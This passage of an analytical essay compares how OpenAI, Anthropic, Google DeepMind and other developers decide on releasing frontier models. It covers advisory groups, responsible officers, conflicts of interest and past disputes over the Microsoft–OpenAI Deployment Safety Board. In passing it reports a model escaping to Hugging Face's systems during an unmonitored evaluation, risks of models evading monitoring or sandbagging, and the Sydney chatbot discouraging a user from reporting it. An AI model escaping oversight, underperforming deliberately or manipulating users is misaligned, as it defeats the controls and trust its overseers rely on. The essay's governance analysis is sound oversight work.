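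OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework because, it said, persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It handles political manipulation through its usage rules, its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave) and investigations of misuse. It also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, but does so outside the framework. So when GPT-Live-1 scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, the result did not fall under any tracked category. The hypothetical voice assistant that imitates a radio presenter would also fall outside the tracked categories, however convincing the imitation.

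Some findings outside the tracked categories can still affect a review. OpenAI keeps a list of research categories, such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or to underperform deliberately in tests. A finding in one of these categories doesn't trigger a review by itself, but if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite the finding.

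It is much harder to tell who decides on everything else. In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its platform safety teams set usage policies, monitor models in production and act against abuse, but most of that work happens after release. OpenAI does not name a person or group in either framework who must rule on a launch when testers find emotional harm or an ordinary product failure. The chief executive presumably has the last word on these too, but without a Safeguards Report or a group with a duty to advise. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter according to OpenAI Foundation, could ask about such a finding if it knew of one.

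OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 narrows this gap a little by listing harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a risk. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand, so the document gives little help to a tester who finds that a model is persuasive and dishonest in the week before launch. For more detail on who governs releases, it refers to Appendix B of the framework that excludes persuasion.

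### The framework in 2026

When it announced that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The SAG's position stayed the same, but its recommendations now also inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks. In Europe, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee these risks.

Another problem with the older framework emerged that summer, when a model reached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, well before any release decision. OpenAI can review a snapshot from the middle of development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could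 do. A review that depends on forecasts offers little protection against that mistake.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The article dated most of the text to 2023, despite a revision in 2025. In its own post that day, OpenAI used the milder word "evolve". It promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It did not say whether the SAG's authority would change.

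The rewrite was already later than OpenAI had expected. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. In the meantime, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were still unspecified. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 version of the framework. In the same announcement, it described the safeguards that this level requires. The SAG may therefore have had to judge Astra's safeguards against a standard that colleagues were still writing, which fixing criteria in advance should prevent.

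OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September, it said it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs, which may or may not be the same project. Its 18 November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, training runs offline and the system halts it automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. SAG has no equivalent power to stop a launch, even when its members are unanimous.

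### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG depends on the staff who write its reports, and in August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

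In both accounts, senior people handle separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Weeks earlier, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Under Appendix B, the SAG oversees the framework with the leader of the safety organisation, so its main partner changed shortly before it had to deal with Astra.

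The Next Web makes a fair argument for spreading the work out. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. But risks can combine, and OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to pursue long tasks alone could get around OpenAI's monitoring and compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. If cyber specialists assess the first ability and somebody else assesses the second, Jain or the SAG has to put the two assessments together. OpenAI does not say in the framework which team writes the Capabilities Report, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reorganisation changed what the SAG reads.

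### If the whole group says no

Suppose a new model reaches High for cybersecurity. Testers get past its safeguards in one afternoon and have it write a working attack on a hospital network. The SAG unanimously finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends releasing the model only to vetted security firms until engineers have rebuilt the classifier. The chief executive thinks the testers were unusually skilled and wants to release the model to everyone without waiting for the new classifier.

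Formally, the unanimity makes no difference. OpenAI sets no voting rule for the group, and the chair makes its final decisions, so Leadership receives one recommendation whether the members agreed or split. The chief executive can reject that recommendation, and the group cannot appeal or delay the launch by asking for more tests.

Elsewhere, the framework does promise that a model at High will not be released without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. A chief executive who accepted the SAG's assessment that the safeguards were insufficient and launched anyway would break that promise. But because Leadership makes all final decisions, it seems the chief executive could instead decide that the safeguards were sufficient, launch, and claim to have kept the promise, which would then depend on the judgement of the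 person who wants to launch.

The board could reverse the decision if the directors heard about it in time. OpenAI gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but Appendix B does not require the chief executive to tell the committee that Leadership has rejected the group's advice.

Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information, but they have to know there is something worth requesting. They can then object through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Staff may be warier of objecting since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SAG and two other bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.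 OpenAI defended the firings as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

The public would learn less, because OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted, but not the SAG's advice or the fact that Leadership rejected it. Outside assessors now have somewhat better access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors might find the weak classifier themselves, even if nobody told them what the SAG had advised.

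### Why a company might prefer advice

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI end Leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would in effect give the SAG a veto. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. OpenAI's framework does not explain why the SAG has no veto, but there are decent arguments for withholding one.

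One argument for denying the SAG a veto is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. If the SAG could block a launch, a chief executive could treat its silence as permission and blame the group when something went wrong. This argument holds only if people can find out what the group advised, and at OpenAI they often can't.

Advisers may also speak more freely when their objection alone doesn't halt the company. With a veto, each objection could cost weeks of revenue, so members might use it only against the most obvious disasters. The executive who appoints them would also have a stronger reason to choose agreeable people. This is a problem for the institute's proposal, because members who serve one-year terms at the chief executive's discretion might seldom use a veto. A veto would probably require a different way of appointing members.

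The SAG also looks at a narrow set of risks, while a chief executive can consider the downsides of a delay, including for people waiting for the model. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help hospitals repair theirs. But the chief executive also has to consider revenue and competitors, and the framework has no rule to keep these considerations out of a judgement about severe harm.

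Speed is the weakest argument for the present rule. When a model turns out to be dangerous, leadership needs to be able to pause or restrict it without waiting for a meeting, but OpenAI could allow that without also letting leadership release models on its own.

In Microsoft's older security process, a joint report went to the executives who could overrule the security advisor, so the advisor was heard without having the last word. An equivalent rule at OpenAI would let the chief executive reject the SAG's advice only in writing and after sending both sides' reasons to the board committee. The chief executive would still decide, but the committee would learn of the disagreement before the launch, in time for the board to reverse the decision.

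## Accountable officers and executive councils at other developers

At OpenAI, a group advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic gives one named officer a share in that decision, while Google DeepMind leaves it to an internal review body. If a single officer approves a dangerous release, it is clear who is accountable. A council can bring more expertise to an unclear finding and is harder for one impatient executive to pressure, but its members can shift responsibility onto one another.

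### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), to carry out the policy. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and decides how to interpret unclear wording. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

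These decisions rest mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans.

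The two officers ordinarily make their decision before they send it, with the report and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors to Anthropic's board. The board and the trust therefore see the internal criticism, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has no stated duty to tell that company's board about rejected advice.

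Both officers must approve, so each appears to have a veto. But Anthropic does not say in the policy what happens if they disagree, or who can appoint or remove the RSO. If the chief executive can remove the RSO, the RSO's veto holds only while the chief executive allows it.

The board and the trust can block Anthropic from going ahead in one situation. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, yet defend going ahead on grounds of marginal risk, which is also the argument behind OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A second opinion makes sense here, but the people who need the approval also oversee the report, and they can avoid a vote by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms.

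Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for instance if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. The company is working towards having reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

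Suppose red-teamers defeat a new model's protections against bioweapon misuse a week before launch. The next Risk Report could be months away, because Anthropic doesn't write one for each release. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The RSO must also approve the relevant deployment decision. But the policy contains no rule on who must bring the finding to the RSO, how severe it must be or how quickly it must arrive.

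Anthropic's policy also covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". So, as at OpenAI, the voice assistant that imitates a radio presenter would have to go through another process.

### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had something closer to a stop-ship criterion. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. The company grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if they weren't ready.

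Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic (2026) also found that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

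Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND, its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

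*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further justification. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This seems the most important of the reasons, because it applies to any stop-ship criterion that depends on judgement. It is also a good argument for giving that judgement to someone who would not bear the consequences, which Anthropic did not do.

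Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The company could also revise the policy at any time, though Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

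Williams and Freund nonetheless think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will not get the same reaction as a pause, which would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any of Anthropic's new reporting, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They argue that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

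On balance, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their preference is fair, but even when a promise has an escape clause, the company has to explain itself. Under the later versions of the old policy, Anthropic had to justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a competitor, and it had said it would then press the US government to act. Under the new policy, it starts with lower safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

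Two promises to delay remain. Both concern highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

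That leaves out the case where one close competitor is careless, or where nobody outside knows how careful it is. This is probably the most common case in a fast race. Anthropic does promise to keep some protections whatever its competitors do, including those against help with chemical and biological weapons. But Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even these commitments.

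It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model yet. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Accelerating research can be enough to meet the threshold, but the promises to delay depend on the company having a particular kind of model.

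Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause voluntarily, and it has since done so. On 30 November, it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first main stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Chief executive Dario Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development, but wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

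The pause is evidence that executives with discretion do not always choose speed. But the same executives can end it when they like, and outsiders have no written condition for judging when they should.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a clear condition for release. Google tests a new frontier model against its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. If the model reaches a threshold for a capability that people could misuse, staff develop safeguards, test them by red teaming and other methods, and assess the residual risk. They must also write a safety case. External deployment takes place "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

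This is a promise not to release without risk acceptance, and on paper it is firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But Google does not say who or what the appropriate governance function is. In the framework's one-paragraph section on governance, Google states that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", along with reviews and escalation procedures. Google names no officer or committee there and gives no voting rule, so a tester who disagrees with a decision cannot learn from the section where to object. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, fairly calls the section thin.

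In a separate report on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The Launch Review forum is probably the "governance function" in the framework, but Google does not make that connection in the report or explain whether the council can overrule the forum.

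What counts as acceptable is also flexible. For misuse, the reviewers can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. Google treats this comparison with competitors as an ordinary part of the assessment. Anthropic requires a vote by the board and the trust to rely heavily on it, and OpenAI requires a public acknowledgement if the company lowers safeguards because of it.

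Google's approval requirement covers some releases that OpenAI's framework does not. Google includes harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, although it calls this threshold exploratory and sets it at severe, large-scale harm. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the governance function must also find the risk acceptable before certain internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure. But Google does not require acceptable deployment safeguards before it continues developing a model. It can also let a few trusted testers use a model before the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

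### Scoring twelve frameworks

METR lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

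A researcher scored the framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the governance criteria and another for the remaining groups, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 24%, Amazon 22%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the provisions a typical company lacked had already been written by another company. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk officer, and only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers.

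The study also describes how some of the other developers handled decisions in their 2025 frameworks:

- **Meta** mentioned a specific leadership team. Its promise to stop development if safeguards failed covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If people could already carry out the attack with another tool, the promise might not apply.
- **Microsoft** delegated risk management for its own models to designated senior executives and made its framework subject to internal audit. It scored no more than 25% for a commitment to halt development when safeguards were inadequate.
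- **Amazon** required evaluators to report any model that exceeded a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. It aimed not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks, but it too scored no more than 25% for a commitment to halt development.
- **xAI**, the company behind the Grok models, scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and 10% for its go/no-go procedure. It said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable.

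Stelling and colleagues scored Meta, Microsoft and Amazon at 75% each for their go/no-go procedures, but concluded that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. These findings are compatible because a company can name the people who review a model without saying whose refusal is final.

These scores measure what companies have written, which is not always what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. A company can also have good procedures that it doesn't publish in its framework. For example, Google's Launch Review forum would have earned no credit in this study because Google describes it in another document.

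Some of the gaps in the ranking would be easy to close. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so Google DeepMind could have raised its overall score from about 20% to 30%, and moved from fifth place to third, by matching Anthropic's governance score. It might have done so without changing any release decisions.

The study also gives credit for having a commitment, even one with little force. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, although the committee cannot stop a release. Anthropic received 10% on the same criterion, although its RSO can apparently refuse approval. xAI's policy on halting development, which says "may temporarily", received 50%, the same score as Anthropic's old promise to pause. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could score the wording differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came second for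 governance.

The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped the pause, so the 49% doesn't describe its current rules.

### Who can block a release

The table compares the published arrangements. The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on Stelling and colleagues' reading of the 2025 frameworks, which those companies may have changed since. "Unclear" in those rows means the study's findings don't settle the point.

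| Developer | Who receives the results | Who decides | Who can block | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, then chief executive | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse a decision; the advisory group cannot block one | None for the group |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO; board and trust afterwards | Chief executive and RSO | Apparently either officer; board or trust if comparison with competitors plays a major role | None stated for a release decision |
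| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance function" | The same body, probably the Launch Review forum | The same body | Escalation procedures, not described |
| Meta | Unclear | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Apparently the same executives | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon | Head of model development, chief security officer, legal counsel | Apparently senior leadership | Unclear | Unclear |
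| xAI | Little or no formal reporting | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### When the judge wants the launch

In a hypothetical case, skilled testers get past a new model's safeguards in 2 of 40 attempts and obtain useful advice on making a pathogen. Biologists disagree about how much the advice would help a beginner. The officer who must judge the finding also leads the research group that built the model and owns shares that will probably rise after the launch.

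A conflict of interest can sway even an honest officer when a test result is ambiguous, because the officer can sincerely choose the convenient interpretation. Clear results leave less risk of this, since anyone can see if the officer ignores the evidence. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that many of the most important results will be ambiguous.

Anthropic's policy guards against such conflicts among outside reviewers. Neither a reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have family or romantic ties to anyone who works there. The policy has no equivalent rule for the RSO or the chief executive. It doesn't require either to step aside from a decision, and it doesn't prevent Anthropic from choosing an RSO who runs research.

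Requiring the chief executive's signature as well as the RSO's helps if the chief executive is the more cautious of the two, but a chief executive has a stake in every launch. Employees can report the RSO's conduct to a board member, but an RSO who interprets an ambiguous test result generously may not be breaking any rule.

At OpenAI, the conflict lies in the normal arrangement, since the chief executive is responsible for both the company's success and the final decision.

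A council should do better, because the research head would be only one of several members. But if the others all rely on the research head to explain the test, or if their own bonuses depend on the same launch, they may just endorse the research head's opinion. Google does not publish enough about its Launch Review forum for outsiders to tell whether its members are independent in these ways.

The conflict of interest was clearest in Amazon's 2025 framework, where the head of the model development team was among those who received the alarming result. That person needs to know about it to fix the model. The chief security officer and the lawyers also received it, which made it harder to conceal, but the study doesn't establish whether either could stop the release. At Cohere, another developer in the study, the chief executive delegated authority over risk to the chief scientist, who could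 easily face the same conflict.

On paper, G42 best separated oversight from research and sales. Its governance board consisted of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them ran the research or sold the product. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. Directors also care about revenue, but they are less likely to have worked on the model themselves.

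Anthropic could address much of this by adding a short requirement to its policy that an RSO with a direct role in the launch hand the decision to a named deputy from outside research. Williams and Freund propose another safeguard, board approval for every model above a certain capability level. Either change would slow the process somewhat, and a deputy would probably understand the model less well than the person who built it. The research head could still explain the evidence to the deputy and answer questions, then leave the room before the deputy decides.

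## The Deployment Safety Board and what directors could see

Directors are further from the tests than any safety officer or launch council, and they learn most of what they know about a model from the executives they supervise. Former OpenAI directors say that in 2022 and 2023 they heard about important releases late, inaccurately or not at all. Three of the disputes involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up to review powerful models before release. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

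### A joint review with no published decision rule

Most of what is public about the DSB comes from Microsoft's (2023) update on its safety policies for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI established the review process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger it. A model that met a threshold was supposed to go through review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which presumably includes its use in a product such as Bing. Unlike the thresholds in later frontier safety frameworks, these triggered only a review, not stronger safeguards.

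Staff prepared detailed documents for each review on how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The documents included adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". By October 2023 the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain how they reached a decision. It is unclear whether one company's objection could block a release, or whether either company could proceed alone if the DSB was split. Microsoft described a review of its own that came after the DSB's and examined the model inside a finished product. It also had a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A model in Bing was therefore supposed to go through both reviews, but Microsoft reportedly skipped the DSB's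 in at least one case.

### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, before the model's public launch in March 2023. Microsoft's earlier statements suggested that it had not used GPT-4 there, but it has since confirmed that it did.

In early 2023, reporters asked Microsoft about old complaints from Indian users of a chatbot called Sydney. The company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It gave Al-Sibai a similar answer for *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, and did not mention GPT-4 in either statement.

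The New York Times raised the matter again in June 2024, in an article about current and former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he said some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

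Two later accounts were more definite. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which describes a GPT-4 test in India that the DSB had not approved. In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on that investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

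| Account | Was it GPT-4? | Had the DSB approved it? | Who at OpenAI knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in 2023, to Semafor and Al-Sibai | "Earlier models" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kokotajlo in 2024, relayed by Platformer | Some employees believed so; Microsoft denied the release | Unclear, but some employees believed the testing was inadequate | Some employees had suspicions |
| Hagey's book, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* | Yes | No | Altman did not tell the board |
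| The New Yorker in 2026, relayed by Madhyamam | Yes, as Microsoft later confirmed | No | OpenAI advised against the test, but its leadership was reportedly not told |

The accounts conflict most on who at OpenAI knew about the test. If OpenAI advised against it, somebody there knew that Microsoft was considering it. Yet Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. According to the same account, chief executive Sam Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally afterwards, reportedly from an employee. Windows Central also reports that Altman was at the meeting.

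Altman's silence means little unless he knew about the test, in which case he knew of a breach of OpenAI's joint safety process with its most important partner and kept it from the directors. The accounts would be consistent if OpenAI's staff objected, Microsoft went ahead without telling anyone senior, and Altman found out some time before the meeting, but this is a guess.

The incident came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the India deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model itself posed no major risk. According to CryptoRank, she was concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

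Campbell's distinction is a good one because staff learn even from a harmless breach what will happen if they skip a review. The researcher Jacob Hilton said this one was "kind of completely ignored", so the next team under pressure could reasonably conclude that DSB approval was optional.

The phrase "downstream deployment" seems broad enough to cover the Bing test in India, and the people using Bing there were members of the public who did not know they were using GPT-4. Microsoft could still argue that a limited test is not a release. An agreement like this should state how many outside users a test can have before it needs approval, because otherwise the team that wants to run the test will decide.

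### The warning about Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of doing this, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning concerned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, and early users soon received both.

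This appears to have been advice from one partner to another, which Microsoft was free to reject. Microsoft later wrote that it had worked with OpenAI on extensive red teaming of the model, and that a team of experts had put the Bing application through many more rounds before the limited preview. That may all be true, but a company can still launch against its testers' advice after thorough testing. Microsoft did not say whether the DSB had finished reviewing GPT-4 when the preview began.

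Some users had complained months earlier. On 23 November 2022, someone started a thread on a Microsoft forum to report that Sydney was "misbehaving", and others added transcripts, which Al-Sibai could not verify. According to Fortune (2023), when an Indian user named Gupta talked about reporting the chatbot, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

After the February launch, Scott told a New York Times journalist who had had a disturbing conversation with the chatbot that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point about lab testing, but Microsoft had also tested a chatbot on the public. The complaints may have been about an older model, and Scott may never have seen them. They were in a customer forum, where a report of a severe failure can go months without anyone treating it as a finding.

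### What directors say they were told

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman may have misunderstood what had been approved or misrepresented it. Either way, directors who believe a review is complete have little reason to ask about it.

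ChatGPT was different because the directors had no claim to check. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch on 30 November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

An executive might honestly have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to tell the directors about. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched. In a staff betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000. The underlying model had also been available to software developers since March 2022.

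Leaving ChatGPT out of board briefings would look deliberate if Altman routinely told directors about smaller products, but ordinary if the board met rarely and discussed only finances and strategy. Microsoft, however, had a few weeks' notice, according to Wall Street Journal reporting covered by Business Standard, so OpenAI evidently thought the launch important enough to mention to a commercial partner.

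The reply also shows the weakness of letting executives decide which launches are important enough to report. They badly misjudged ChatGPT's importance and, by this account, did so in good faith. If OpenAI had required executives to tell directors about every public release, they could have done so with one email.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was about whether it needed a review. In a deposition for the Musk trial, McCauley said that Altman had wrongly claimed to have legal advice that the model did not need review by an internal safety board, probably the DSB. The trial report on Sarkari Forms refers to a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, but this appears to mix up two events, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after the Bing test.

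McCauley's testimony does not establish whether the model needed a review. The DSB's triggers were based on capability, so the companies might have exempted a new version no more capable than one they had already reviewed. OpenAI's current framework has a similar exemption. But if McCauley is right, OpenAI's lawyers had not given the advice that Altman relied on, and a director who heard "legal says it's fine" would probably have asked no further questions.

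McCauley testified that by the time of the firing, doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company's for-profit arm. According to Piedmont Exedra, this worried her because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors then used their greatest power and dismissed the chief executive. They failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go, and he returned within days. In an opinion article the following May, Toner and McCauley argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, Fortune (2024) reported.

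Dismissal was also poorly suited to the problem. The directors could not use it to find out which other reviews the company had skipped, and a board can hardly threaten it over each missing document.

### The Safety and Security Committee

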